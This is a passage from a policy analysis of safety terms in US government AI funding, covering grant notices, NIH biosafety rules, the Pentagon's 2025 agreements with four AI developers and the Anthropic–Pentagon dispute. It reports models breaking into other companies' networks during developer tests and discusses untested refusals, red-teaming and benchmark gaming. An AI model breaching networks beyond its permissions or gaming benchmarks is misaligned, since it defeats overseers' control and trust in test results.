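Only nine of the 407, about 2%, put an explicit guardrail on how recipients could develop or use AI. Some called for disclosure. In a 2024 notice, for example, the Energy Department told applicants to describe their AI methods and name the people responsible. Others discouraged or banned AI. The Library of Congress barred the use of generative AI to produce teaching materials, and the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning in a programme on water pollution. The closest thing to a safety test was in a 2018 notice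 from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, which required winners to submit their prototype tools against human trafficking for a third-party audit.

The absence of AI conditions is most striking in sensitive fields. Bateyko and Levy count 25 notices in areas such as policing, education and health care. If an agency bought AI for its own use in these areas, OMB's rules might require an impact assessment, testing before use and continued monitoring. Bateyko and Levy add that a notice alone is not enough to determine whether a particular use would fall under those rules. OMB's 2024 memorandum expressly exempted grants from these requirements, although advocacy groups had asked OMB to include them. The Trump administration's 2025 replacement does not cover grants either.

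The study has important gaps. Agencies do not have to upload the full text of their notices, and the two big research funders, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), are missing from the study entirely. Readers can therefore learn little from the count about the grants that pay for university AI research. Bateyko and Levy also counted a rule only if the agency tied it to AI, so their count leaves out general data protection terms that happen to restrict AI systems.

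Notices also differ from awards. An agency may write a special condition into one recipient's agreement, and a recipient whose notice suggested machine learning may never use any. Many spending records are too short or vague to show whether either happened. HUD's records, for example, never mention that recipients bought cameras. The study is therefore good evidence that agencies seldom announce AI conditions in advance, but weaker evidence about what recipients had to do. Most of these recipients are researchers or users of AI, and few are likely to be companies training frontier models.

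### A proposal for more oversight

The Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, a policy memo written for the administration taking office in 2025, draws on this study and proposes oversight at each stage of a competitive grant. Applicants would disclose any plan to use AI, with more detail for risky uses. OMB could add an AI risk assessment to its grant rules. Agencies would share information on risks and applicants' records, put technical experts on review panels, and fund work on measuring AI's harms. After the award, they would monitor how recipients use AI, and Congress could require them to cut off funding to recipients that broke AI terms repeatedly or egregiously.

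The memo concedes that strict conditions could put off good applicants, that grants are supposed to be hands-off, and that the burden would fall hardest on small recipients. A city health department that wants software to predict missed appointments may have nobody who can assess it for bias, while a large university has a compliance office. Bateyko and Levy report testimony to Congress that merely certifying compliance can delay applicants or shut them out. They also note the objection that agencies overstep by imposing conditions Congress never enacted. To ease the burden, the memo proposes light disclosure for routine uses and help with audits for less established developers.

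Agencies' lack of expertise is a harder problem. One State Department notice restricted AI projects partly because the department had nobody who could evaluate them. The memo proposes bringing in experts through hiring and exchanges with other employers. But it also reports that agencies' audits concentrate on fraud and that agencies almost never withhold money when a recipient breaks the substantive terms of a grant. A threat to cut off funding would therefore change little unless agencies became more willing to carry it out.

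The memo's suggestion that agencies consider metrics they could apply to AI projects in general could backfire. The memo itself describes a National Institute of Justice contest in forecasting reoffending that, according to researchers, rewarded entrants for exploiting the scoring with trivial solutions. Holmstrom and Milgrom identified this problem with paying for whatever is easy to measure. Disclosure before the award looks like the better place to start, since it places a fairly small burden on applicants and comes while the agency can still choose somebody else.

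### How biology ties safety rules to research money

For nearly 50 years, biologists have worked under safety conditions attached to grants. NIH wrote its Guidelines in the 1970s for recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. The Guidelines now also cover synthetic genetic material. George Washington University's *Recombinant DNA Safety* describes them as "technically not a regulation", but institutions that accept NIH funding must follow them as a condition of that funding.

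NIH's recombinant DNA rules cover much more than the work NIH pays for. If a single recombinant DNA project at an institution has NIH support, all such projects that the institution conducts or sponsors must comply, according to NIH's *IBC Frequently Asked Questions* (2009). A university with such a project therefore cannot avoid the rules by using a company's money for a risky experiment. An institution that fails to comply risks losing NIH support, which could be worth far more than the budget of the project that broke the rules.

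Institutions handle day-to-day oversight. Each must set up an Institutional Biosafety Committee and register it with NIH, and researchers must register their experiments with the committee unless the Guidelines exempt them. For the most sensitive categories of experiment, researchers need approval from both the committee and NIH before starting, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026). Institutions must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures to dangerous agents immediately. NIH (2026) notes in a comparison of the current rules with a proposed replacement that the public can get these reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

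This arrangement means NIH doesn't have to inspect every laboratory, but it leaves the checking to people whose own institution wants the research to go ahead. Still, the committee sees experiments before they happen and has to answer for them to a funder the institution depends on heavily.

NIH published a draft successor to the Guidelines in August 2026 and asked for comments by 19 October. The draft would extend the rules from genetic engineering to laboratory research with biohazards generally, including natural pathogens and toxins. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would apply them to contracts and OTs as well as grants, and to research paid for by others at any institution that receives NIH money. An institution would give NIH a written assurance of compliance instead of registering its committee. The assurance would need NIH's approval and would last four years. The policy would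 take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so it cannot bind anyone before spring 2027.

### The 2025 order on dangerous biological research

The Guidelines rely mostly on institutions to police themselves. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that added much heavier penalties for one class of work, "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen or toxin more harmful or easier to spread, with significant consequences for society. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) requires agencies to put four terms into every life-science grant and contract:

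- the recipient agrees that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay;
- it certifies that it does not take part in or fund certain dangerous research abroad;
- its employer or institution may be held responsible for its violations;
- violators may lose current funding at once and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

The first term matters because the False Claims Act punishes false statements only if they are material to payment. A recipient that has agreed that compliance is material will find it harder to argue later that its breach was a technicality.

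The order also displaced a policy on risky pathogen research that the Biden administration had issued in 2024. That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Trump signed his order the day before and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement, which took more than a year.

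The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Work that might be dangerous can be funded only after an independent federal body has reviewed it. Lead researchers must attest in writing whether their proposal falls into either group, and their institution must certify that the application is truthful. Each year, the review body may audit up to 25% of the attestations that a proposal falls into neither group. If it later appears that funded work may meet the definition, the researcher must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. The policy also extends the order's enforcement terms to OTs.

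In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presents the policy as the first explicit ban on research that can endanger American lives. Scientists gave it mixed reviews, and even some who want tighter rules fear that its vague wording will leave researchers less sure of what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy does draw a fine distinction, since it bans a project with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome but may send one that merely has the potential for it to review. Infectious disease experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also object that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

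In late 2026, much of the policy still depended on further rules. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), all research already flagged as potentially dangerous stays on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. The law firm Jones Day's summary of the policy (2026), dated 17 November, mentions no agency guidance, but notes that stopping privately funded work of this kind would need new legislation.

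The government is deferring safety requirements on a large scale here, but flagged experiments stay paused while it works out the details. When an agency defers a safety requirement in an agreement for an AI system, its staff can normally keep using the model. Pausing the experiments protects the public better if the research is as dangerous as the government believes, but does more harm if the research would have helped against the next outbreak.

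### What carries over to AI companies

NIH can set rules for a whole university because the university needs its money. AI developers mostly do not depend on grants. In the notices that Bateyko and Levy studied, the average maximum award for AI-related programmes was between $250,000 and $8 million at nearly every agency. A frontier developer would probably refuse a grant of that size if accepting it meant submitting every model it trains to a safety committee.

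The same problem weakens the penalties. In the earlier worked example, a developer saved $7 million by skipping safety work and had $100 million at stake, so a 7% chance of detection was enough to deter it. If the government audited a quarter of negative attestations, its auditors would need to recognise only 28% of the false ones they examined to reach that 7%. But a developer that receives only $2 million a year in federal research money would lose $10 million from a five-year ban. Deterring it would take a 70% chance of detection, which auditing a quarter of the attestations cannot provide. Liability under the False Claims Act would increase the developer's potential loss by an amount that depends on the claim.

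Government contracts give an agency more leverage. In its policy, the U.S. government urges institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that not doing so may affect their eligibility for federal funding and contracts. An AI company that doesn't want grants may still want to sell to the Defense Department, in which case a similar warning would give it some reason to adopt oversight of its unfunded work.

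Biological safety rules also offer a way to influence suppliers that receive no grants. Under the 2025 order, agencies that fund life-science research must ensure that synthetic DNA comes from companies that follow the government's screening framework, which is meant to keep dangerous sequences from reaching the wrong buyer. Agencies could similarly require grant recipients to buy AI only from developers that have passed an outside test. This would help most where many recipients buy the same few models, and recipients would not each have to do their own assessment.

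Somebody would have to write that test, and DNA screening shows how hard that can be. The screening standard was due to change on 13 October 2026, from catching sequences that resemble known threats to catching those with dangerous functions. Eleven days before that date, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the promised guidance had not appeared. AI evaluators face much the same difficulty when they move from checking for a fixed list of forbidden answers to assessing what a model can help somebody do.

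Attestation before the work begins would carry over less well to AI. A virologist can usually name the organism and the planned change in advance, but an AI developer may discover what a model can do only after training it. The duty to keep checking, stop and report within 24 hours seems a better fit, as long as the funder clearly specifies which capabilities trigger it.

The biological rules cover very little AI development. Purely computational work, including designing new biological agents with software, falls outside the 2026 ban unless it involves a country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government instead set up a group to monitor AI in biology. The policy's definition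 of a research institution includes corporations, so an AI company that takes federal life-science money could still come under the policy and would then have to assess all its life-science research.

### Computing time and data

Governments also support AI work in kind. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission draws on the department's supercomputers and scientific data, and the National AI Research Resource gives researchers access to computing, data and models. Any safety requirements depend on the agreement a company signs or the access terms a researcher accepts, and these may differ between providers within the same programme.

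Support of this kind suits some safety terms better than money does, because a laboratory that owns the computer can record what runs on it, restrict who copies a sensitive dataset and stop a job partway through. The laboratory can therefore see some of the developer's effort that a funder who only sends money cannot. Once the developer takes a trained model elsewhere, the laboratory can no longer monitor it this way and would need a contractual right to test the model or receive incident reports.

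The biological policy defines an award as "the provision of funds", so an allocation of computing hours would arguably not count as one. An agency that wanted the same duties to apply to computing hours would have to write them into the access agreement.

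## The Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements with four AI developers

In June and July 2025, the Defense Department signed prototype other transaction agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), created in 2022 to support AI projects across the armed forces, made all four awards. The companies already had large commercial businesses, and the agreements would include a safety requirement only if someone asked for one.

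### Ceilings and commitments

OpenAI's award came first, in mid-June. According to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, CDAO wanted the company to prototype "agentic workflows", in which AI agents carry out mundane tasks with limited supervision. The other three awards followed on 14 July. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) values each at $200 million and describes the work in nearly identical sentences, as developing prototypes for national security problems in both "warfighting and enterprise domains". CDAO (2025) named xAI in its own announcement that day, but the contract notice does not use that name and lists the third recipient as AIQ Phase LLC, of San Francisco.

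The $200 million is a ceiling, the most the department can spend under each agreement as it stands. At award, the department had obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 to each company, about 1% of the ceiling. For all four companies together, that is just under $8 million out of a possible $800 million. The larger figure was more widely repeated. Google's announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), uses the word "ceiling" in the text but not in the title.

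OpenAI's agreement shows that an award can stay far below its ceiling. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial database's copy of the federal entry, shows that the department extended the agreement's end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and that the award's potential value rose by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The entry dates from the end of March 2026 and may lag behind the agreement, but Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, also puts the obligation at $2 million. He found that OpenAI had a separate contract to train Cyber Command's staff on an AI platform, worth $3.5 million, which is more than CDAO had committed under the prototype agreement.

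HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* shows $1,999,998 for Anthropic as of August 2025 and an end date of July 2027. That date fits the two-year term Anthropic announced but not the department's estimate that work would finish in July 2026. HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* shows the same amount for Google.

According to their entries, the OpenAI and Anthropic awards qualified as prototype OTs through significant participation by a nontraditional contractor, the first of the four entry conditions in section 4022. Neither entry reports any money from outside the government. Both describe the award as competed, which should leave the government able to award follow-on production contracts.

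DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* calls the awards indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, under which an agency orders what it needs up to a maximum. But the department's notices and the award records list them as other transactions (OTs), so the standard remedies in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) do not apply.

### How much leverage the money gives

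Spread over two years, the $200 million ceiling is $100 million a year. That is about 1.1% of Anthropic's projected yearly revenue at the end of 2025, which the Financial Times, as cited by Poulson, put at $9 billion. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing a source, that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, which lowers the share to about 0.15%. The money obligated, also spread over two years, was about 0.01% of the $9 billion.

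When a developer grows this fast, an agency loses more bargaining power by deferring safety requirements. Agencies usually lose some after making an award, and this developer was also becoming less dependent on the agency. If the department had put off a demanding test from December to July, it would have been negotiating with a company to which the award mattered about a seventh as much.

In the earlier worked example, a developer saved $7 million by skipping two months of safety testing. If the department could withhold only $2 million, the developer would still profit even if it were caught every time. The unspent $198 million matters more if the developer expects to receive it. In that case, if the department would cancel all of it, a 3.5% chance of being caught would be enough to deter the developer.

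But the developer also avoids the cost of filling a cancelled order. If a fifth of the price is profit, the developer has about $40 million to lose, and the chance of being caught has to be about 18%. If it also thinks there is only one chance in four that the department will ever place the orders, the required chance rises to about 71%. A ceiling gives the funder leverage only to the extent that the developer expects the orders to be placed. The profit margin and odds are invented, like the rest of the example.

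The awards were probably worth more to the companies than their dollar value. OpenAI launched an initiative for government customers alongside its award, which Breaking Defense read as a sign that it expected further contracts. A company hoping for years of defence work has a reason to keep the department happy even when the current payment is trivial. The department also has powers outside the agreements, as Anthropic discovered in 2026 after refusing to extend its work to classified networks without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both kinds of pressure can exist without a safety term, and either could lead a developer to relax its safeguards as easily as to strengthen them.

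### What the companies agreed to provide

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of the agreements and their amendments, which the news site obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and published in September 2026. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, has posted them online. The government heavily redacted many of the pages.

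The readable parts of all four agreements provide for sharing information in both directions. The companies give the department access to their best language models and comment on its plans for adopting AI. In return, they may receive briefings on military missions and threats, the department's AI plans, and "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", which are collections of test questions based on military work.

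Sharing those benchmarks could make the models better at what the military needs, but it could also make the benchmarks less useful as tests. A developer that has the questions can train on them, deliberately or not, and its model's score will then be a poor measure of how the model handles new problems. The department could avoid this by withholding some questions.

Under other terms, the companies share their expertise. They brief officials on how their models perform, how customers use them and where the technology is heading. Google's briefings also cover adversaries' AI techniques. The companies run training seminars, and their engineers and policy experts join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis or operation. They also take part in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting what could go wrong with upcoming AI models.

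| Term | What the developer provides | Safety requirement or advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Access to models; comments on the department's AI strategy | Advice |
| Performance briefings | Results, case studies and expected trends | Advice, unless the briefing has to cover safety failures |
| Seminars | Training for military staff, including Google's on "responsible AI" | Advice, though it may prevent some misuse |
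| Tabletop exercises | Engineers and policy experts to take part | Advice |
| Risk forecasting | Predictions of dangers from near-term models | A reporting requirement, with no stated duty to act on the report |
| Testing and refinement (OpenAI) | Models adapted to "national security problem sets" | Unclear; the parties dispute the one readable definition |

Risk forecasting comes closest to a safety requirement that applies to all four companies. The agreements give two purposes for it, to "avoid strategic surprise" and to mitigate the risks of coming models, and the second fits the definition of a safety requirement. But the forecasts cover future models rather than the ones analysts use today, and a developer could satisfy the published wording by delivering a forecast without changing its product.

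The testing term appears in a later version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the company was to deliver "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The agreement defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Testing how rarely a model refuses measures its obedience, so unless the department also tests for harmful compliance, removing safeguards that the department would want to keep could improve a model's score.

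OpenAI denies that it agreed to this. Its spokesperson said the document was an earlier draft from the department, and that the department removed the language from the final agreement after OpenAI rejected it. A department spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept notes that it requested only final documents and that none it received was marked as a draft. Both sides signed a separate paper on 6 February 2026 recording OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version P00003. A government lawyer confirmed that the disputed text was the executed contract, withdrew that confirmation within hours, and later said the text was not the final version. Neither side had produced the correct version when The Intercept published its article.

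The department seems to have asked OpenAI for minimal refusals, as the company's own account implies. Whether OpenAI agreed to that language will remain uncertain until someone releases the signed agreement. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the request probably means few safeguards or none. A milder reading is that an intelligence analyst who asks about an enemy's explosives needs an answer that a public chatbot might reasonably withhold.

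### What the department deferred and what it did not ask for

In the summer of 2025, DefenseScoop asked CDAO whether anyone had vetted the models for military use before the awards. An official replied that the department would assess the "opportunities and risks" as part of the prototyping. Deferring the assessment is defensible for a prototype, but the official did not say who would run the assessment, what would count as failure, or what would happen after a failure. Those are the points that most need settling at award.

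Later versions of the agreements add deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Some of the new deliverables may be safety requirements. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, has a section headed "System Oversight" that the government blacked out completely, along with the text under the testing heading. The documents released for Google and xAI have no oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks, which might include one.

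The parties also seem to have left the limits on use unsettled. In June 2025 an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that all uses had to comply with the company's policies, which the official said forbid using its models to develop or use weapons. Meanwhile, the department was announcing prototypes for warfighting. Both statements could be true of an agreement that begins with planning and logistics, but a company that wanted its policy to still apply if plans changed would have needed to write it into the agreement.

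The terms that The Intercept describes omit four familiar safety requirements: that a developer pass a test before staff use its model, admit an outside evaluator, report incidents, and give notice when it changes the model. The redacted text could include any of these. Still, the official who answered DefenseScoop had an obvious opportunity to mention a required test and spoke only of "risk management practices". It seems more likely that the department did not ask for a test at the start than that it asked for one and did not mention it.

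Even a strict test in these agreements would have covered only part of the military's use of such models. According to CDAO's announcement, staff could also access recent generative models through an Army workspace run on software from the company Ask Sage, and through platforms such as Maven Smart System. Those services have their own contracts, so an office that wanted one safety standard for a given model would have to get it into each contract.

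### Who tests the models

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, thought CDAO had missed an easy chance to reassure people. He was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department later merged into CDAO, and he told DefenseScoop that he used to make a point of discussing testing in public without revealing sensitive details. He wanted CDAO to say plainly that it would work with the four companies to understand how they test their models, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

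Shanahan does not object to experiments, but he is concerned about operational use, such as an officer relying on an intelligence assessment that a model helped write. For that, he thinks the department needs both the companies' own test results and the ability to run tests itself. He also asked whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. With the weights, the government could do far more than it can with ordinary access, such as rerun a test on a version that it knows the developer has not changed.

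Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to the outlet's questions. Developers have good reasons to withhold weights, since a stolen copy would give away their main asset and might let a hostile state run the model without safeguards. Without the weights, the department can still question a model and score its answers, but it depends on the developer to say whether the model the department tested last month is the one its staff are using now.

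When asked about testing, Anthropic cited its "rigorous safety testing", public rankings in which its models resisted manipulation better than others, and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This is more than the other three offered. Outsiders can at least use the rankings to compare models, but the certificate concerns the company's management and is little evidence of whether Claude is reliable enough for a particular military task.

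Khlaaf went further than Shanahan, telling DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the four awards did, and that published results suggest the models would fall short of the usual thresholds for critical military systems. She accepted that some research projects need no such assessment. But the department had announced that these prototypes would address critical national security challenges, and in her view a prototype can do damage before anyone deploys it. For example, if engineers fine-tune a model on military data, an outsider may be able to extract some of that data by studying the model's answers. Anthropic's announcement describes "prototypes fine-tuned on DOD data". The risk depends on who can query the fine-tuned model, and an agreement could restrict that access from the start.

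Her other example was xAI's model Grok, which had recently praised Hitler after the company changed its standing instructions. A test of Grok the week before might have found nothing wrong. A funder worried about this would need to assess the model before award and include a term requiring notice of such changes and a new test after them.

Khlaaf also objects to the risk-forecasting term. She told The Intercept that developers have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have included little evidence and focused on risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. She wants independent assessment instead. Her doubts grew after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests, and she questioned whether these firms should help build the guardrails at all.

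The opposite argument, made in the agreements, is that frontier developers have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of what is coming next. Developers do know things that no outside assessor could, such as what a half-trained model can already do. The disclosures Khlaaf cites support both sides to some extent, because they show that the companies' controls failed but also that a developer will sometimes report an embarrassing failure.

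The department has an unusual chance to check the forecasts by comparing them, because they come from four rivals. Each company has a reason to point out dangers that its competitors play down, and a risk that only one company omits would be easy to notice. Comparison would not reveal a bias they all share, and all four profit from the belief that the military must adopt AI quickly. Forecasts also cannot replace testing the models in use. The agreements pay fixed amounts, and Tirole advises monitoring quality more closely under such contracts.

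### Why the department chose OTs

CDAO gave speed as a main reason for the agreements. It made the awards under its own authority and presented them as proof that defence purchasing can "move at the speed of emerging technology". It also wanted access to the companies' engineers and hoped the companies would come to understand military problems better. GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) quotes the Defense Secretary's March 2025 memorandum, in which he complained that the department had struggled to adapt a purchasing process designed for hardware to software.

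The second reason is that OTs bring in companies that avoid FAR contracts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, accepts that OTs may do this. HSToday's *Defense Department’s Use of OTAs Has Spiked ‘Significantly,’ GAO Finds*, which covers an older GAO review, reports that 88% of the department's prototype OTs included nontraditional firms. The argument is weaker for these AI developers, because OpenAI was already working with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, and Anthropic was reaching defence users through Palantir and Amazon. But an OT let the department deal with them directly and on terms it could shape.

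The department's best reason for using prototype agreements is that their terms can change as the technology does. It lengthened OpenAI's agreement and extended it to classified networks without starting again. It could also have added a safety test whenever it learned what to test for, provided that officials wanted the test and got the developer to agree.

### What auditors and the public can see

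GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that defence officials see advantages in OTs but also risks, including less oversight of contractors' costs than under standard contracts. Many of them therefore switch to standard contracts when a prototype goes into production. That switch would be a natural time to add a safety requirement, since the department could then enforce it with the FAR's remedies. But GAO also found that the department does not track critical information that would help it judge whether OTs are working as intended. So officials would have little evidence of which terms had helped earlier prototypes.

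GAO found a similar gap in AI purchases generally. It examined 13 acquisitions in depth at four agencies, including the Defense Department, and FedScoop reports that the auditors analysed 44 AI contracts and agreements in all, the latest from February 2025. The agencies had not been systematically collecting lessons from their AI acquisitions. This is a particular problem with OTs, because each negotiator has to work out the safety terms afresh, while the company can draw on its other negotiations. Basic internal checks have sometimes failed too. Of the 11 transactions GAO studied closely in its older review, the department awarded two before the appropriate officials had reviewed them.

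The public has even less information. Poulson explains that USASpending.gov, the government's main spending website, omits OTs because they fall outside the FAR. For years anyone could look them up in a separate procurement database, but in late February 2026 the government began redirecting that database's visitors to a site that requires an account to see the records. The database's interface for automated queries still worked when he wrote. The entries give the sum, the dates and the type of agreement, but nothing about tests or limits on use. The terms of these four agreements became public only through a lawsuit, more than a year after the awards.

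Congress's auditors may not have a guaranteed right to the companies' records either. Section 4022's audit right normally begins at $5 million, and the department had obligated less than half that amount to each company. It is arguable whether the threshold applies to the amount obligated or to the $200 million ceiling.

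## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over use restrictions

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement seems to have left open whether a developer may prohibit lawful uses of its model. The Defense Department raised the question within months, and by September 2026 two federal courts had ruled in opposite ways on the actions it took next. The most detailed account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

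American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use. Both prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

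### From a negotiation to a ban

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

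On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in an AI strategy memorandum, which called for "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services within 180 days. After that, Michael could presumably have accepted Anthropic's two exceptions only by departing from Hegseth's policy.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

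The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

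The paperwork came afterwards, starting on Monday 2 March, when Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment. The next day, Hegseth signed two designations, one under section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which protects the department's national security systems, and one under section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. But Michael was still negotiating, and on 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

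### The case for the Pentagon

Hegseth objected most to a company having a "veto" over military operations. Congress, the President and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and voters can replace the politicians among them, while a company's executives answer to its owners. If every supplier could add its own restrictions, commanders would have to plan around the policies of each firm whose software was in their systems, and those firms could forbid uses that Congress had deliberately allowed. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems and then keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

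The department could point to two episodes. Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Still, a commander would reasonably want to know before an operation that the supplier did not object.

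The government's other argument is that a later version of Claude might contain a new refusal, which testers might miss because they can try only a limited number of situations. Claude's behaviour comes from training that the department cannot inspect, and Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

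Michael originally made a stronger claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The government stopped defending that claim after Anthropic explained that it cannot access a model once the department has deployed it. This correction does not affect the argument about future models. Every developer could hide something in an update, but Anthropic had also said there were lawful tasks it did not want its model to perform.

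Ordinary termination would not have removed that risk, the government argued, because Claude also reached the department inside other contractors' products.

### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic agreed that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and it declined two of the many uses the department might have for a language model.

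Amodei defended the limit on weapons by arguing, based on Anthropic's own training and testing, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. He defended the limit on surveillance mainly by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, though he also thought that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

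The limit on weapons is easier to defend against the charge of a veto, because a manufacturer that says its product is unfit for some purpose gives the customer useful information. The surveillance limit depends more on a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, and the government says such judgements belong to elected officials. Anthropic answers that it was not trying to stop anyone else from selling the department a model for surveillance.

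The department could also have bought another model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Instead, the government applied a label that Anthropic expected to cost the company between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone, if all the measures stood.

Anthropic says the government imposed these penalties because of the company's speech. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had discussed them in the press. In announcing the designation, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". Michael's assessment listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

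### The California judgment

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and granted summary judgment on 27 August, ruling for the company on almost everything.

Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts and hacking. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and she found no articulable reason to suspect that it would secretly damage a model. The department tests each new version of Claude before using it and decides when to install it. She thought the risk of something harmful slipping through applied to many suppliers of defence software.

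Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The statute requires the Secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to tell Congress which ones he considered, but his letters to the committees named none. The department's regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was running the negotiations.

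On the free speech claim, the government had to show that it would have imposed the same penalties if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Judge Lin found that it had not shown this. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until newspapers reported the dispute. The government's lawyers also said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have been enough to spare the company the penalties.

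The government replied that it would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, that officials wanted a public punishment followed by a quiet deal. The continued talks seem to support neither view, since an official who cared only about the contract term would also have kept talking.

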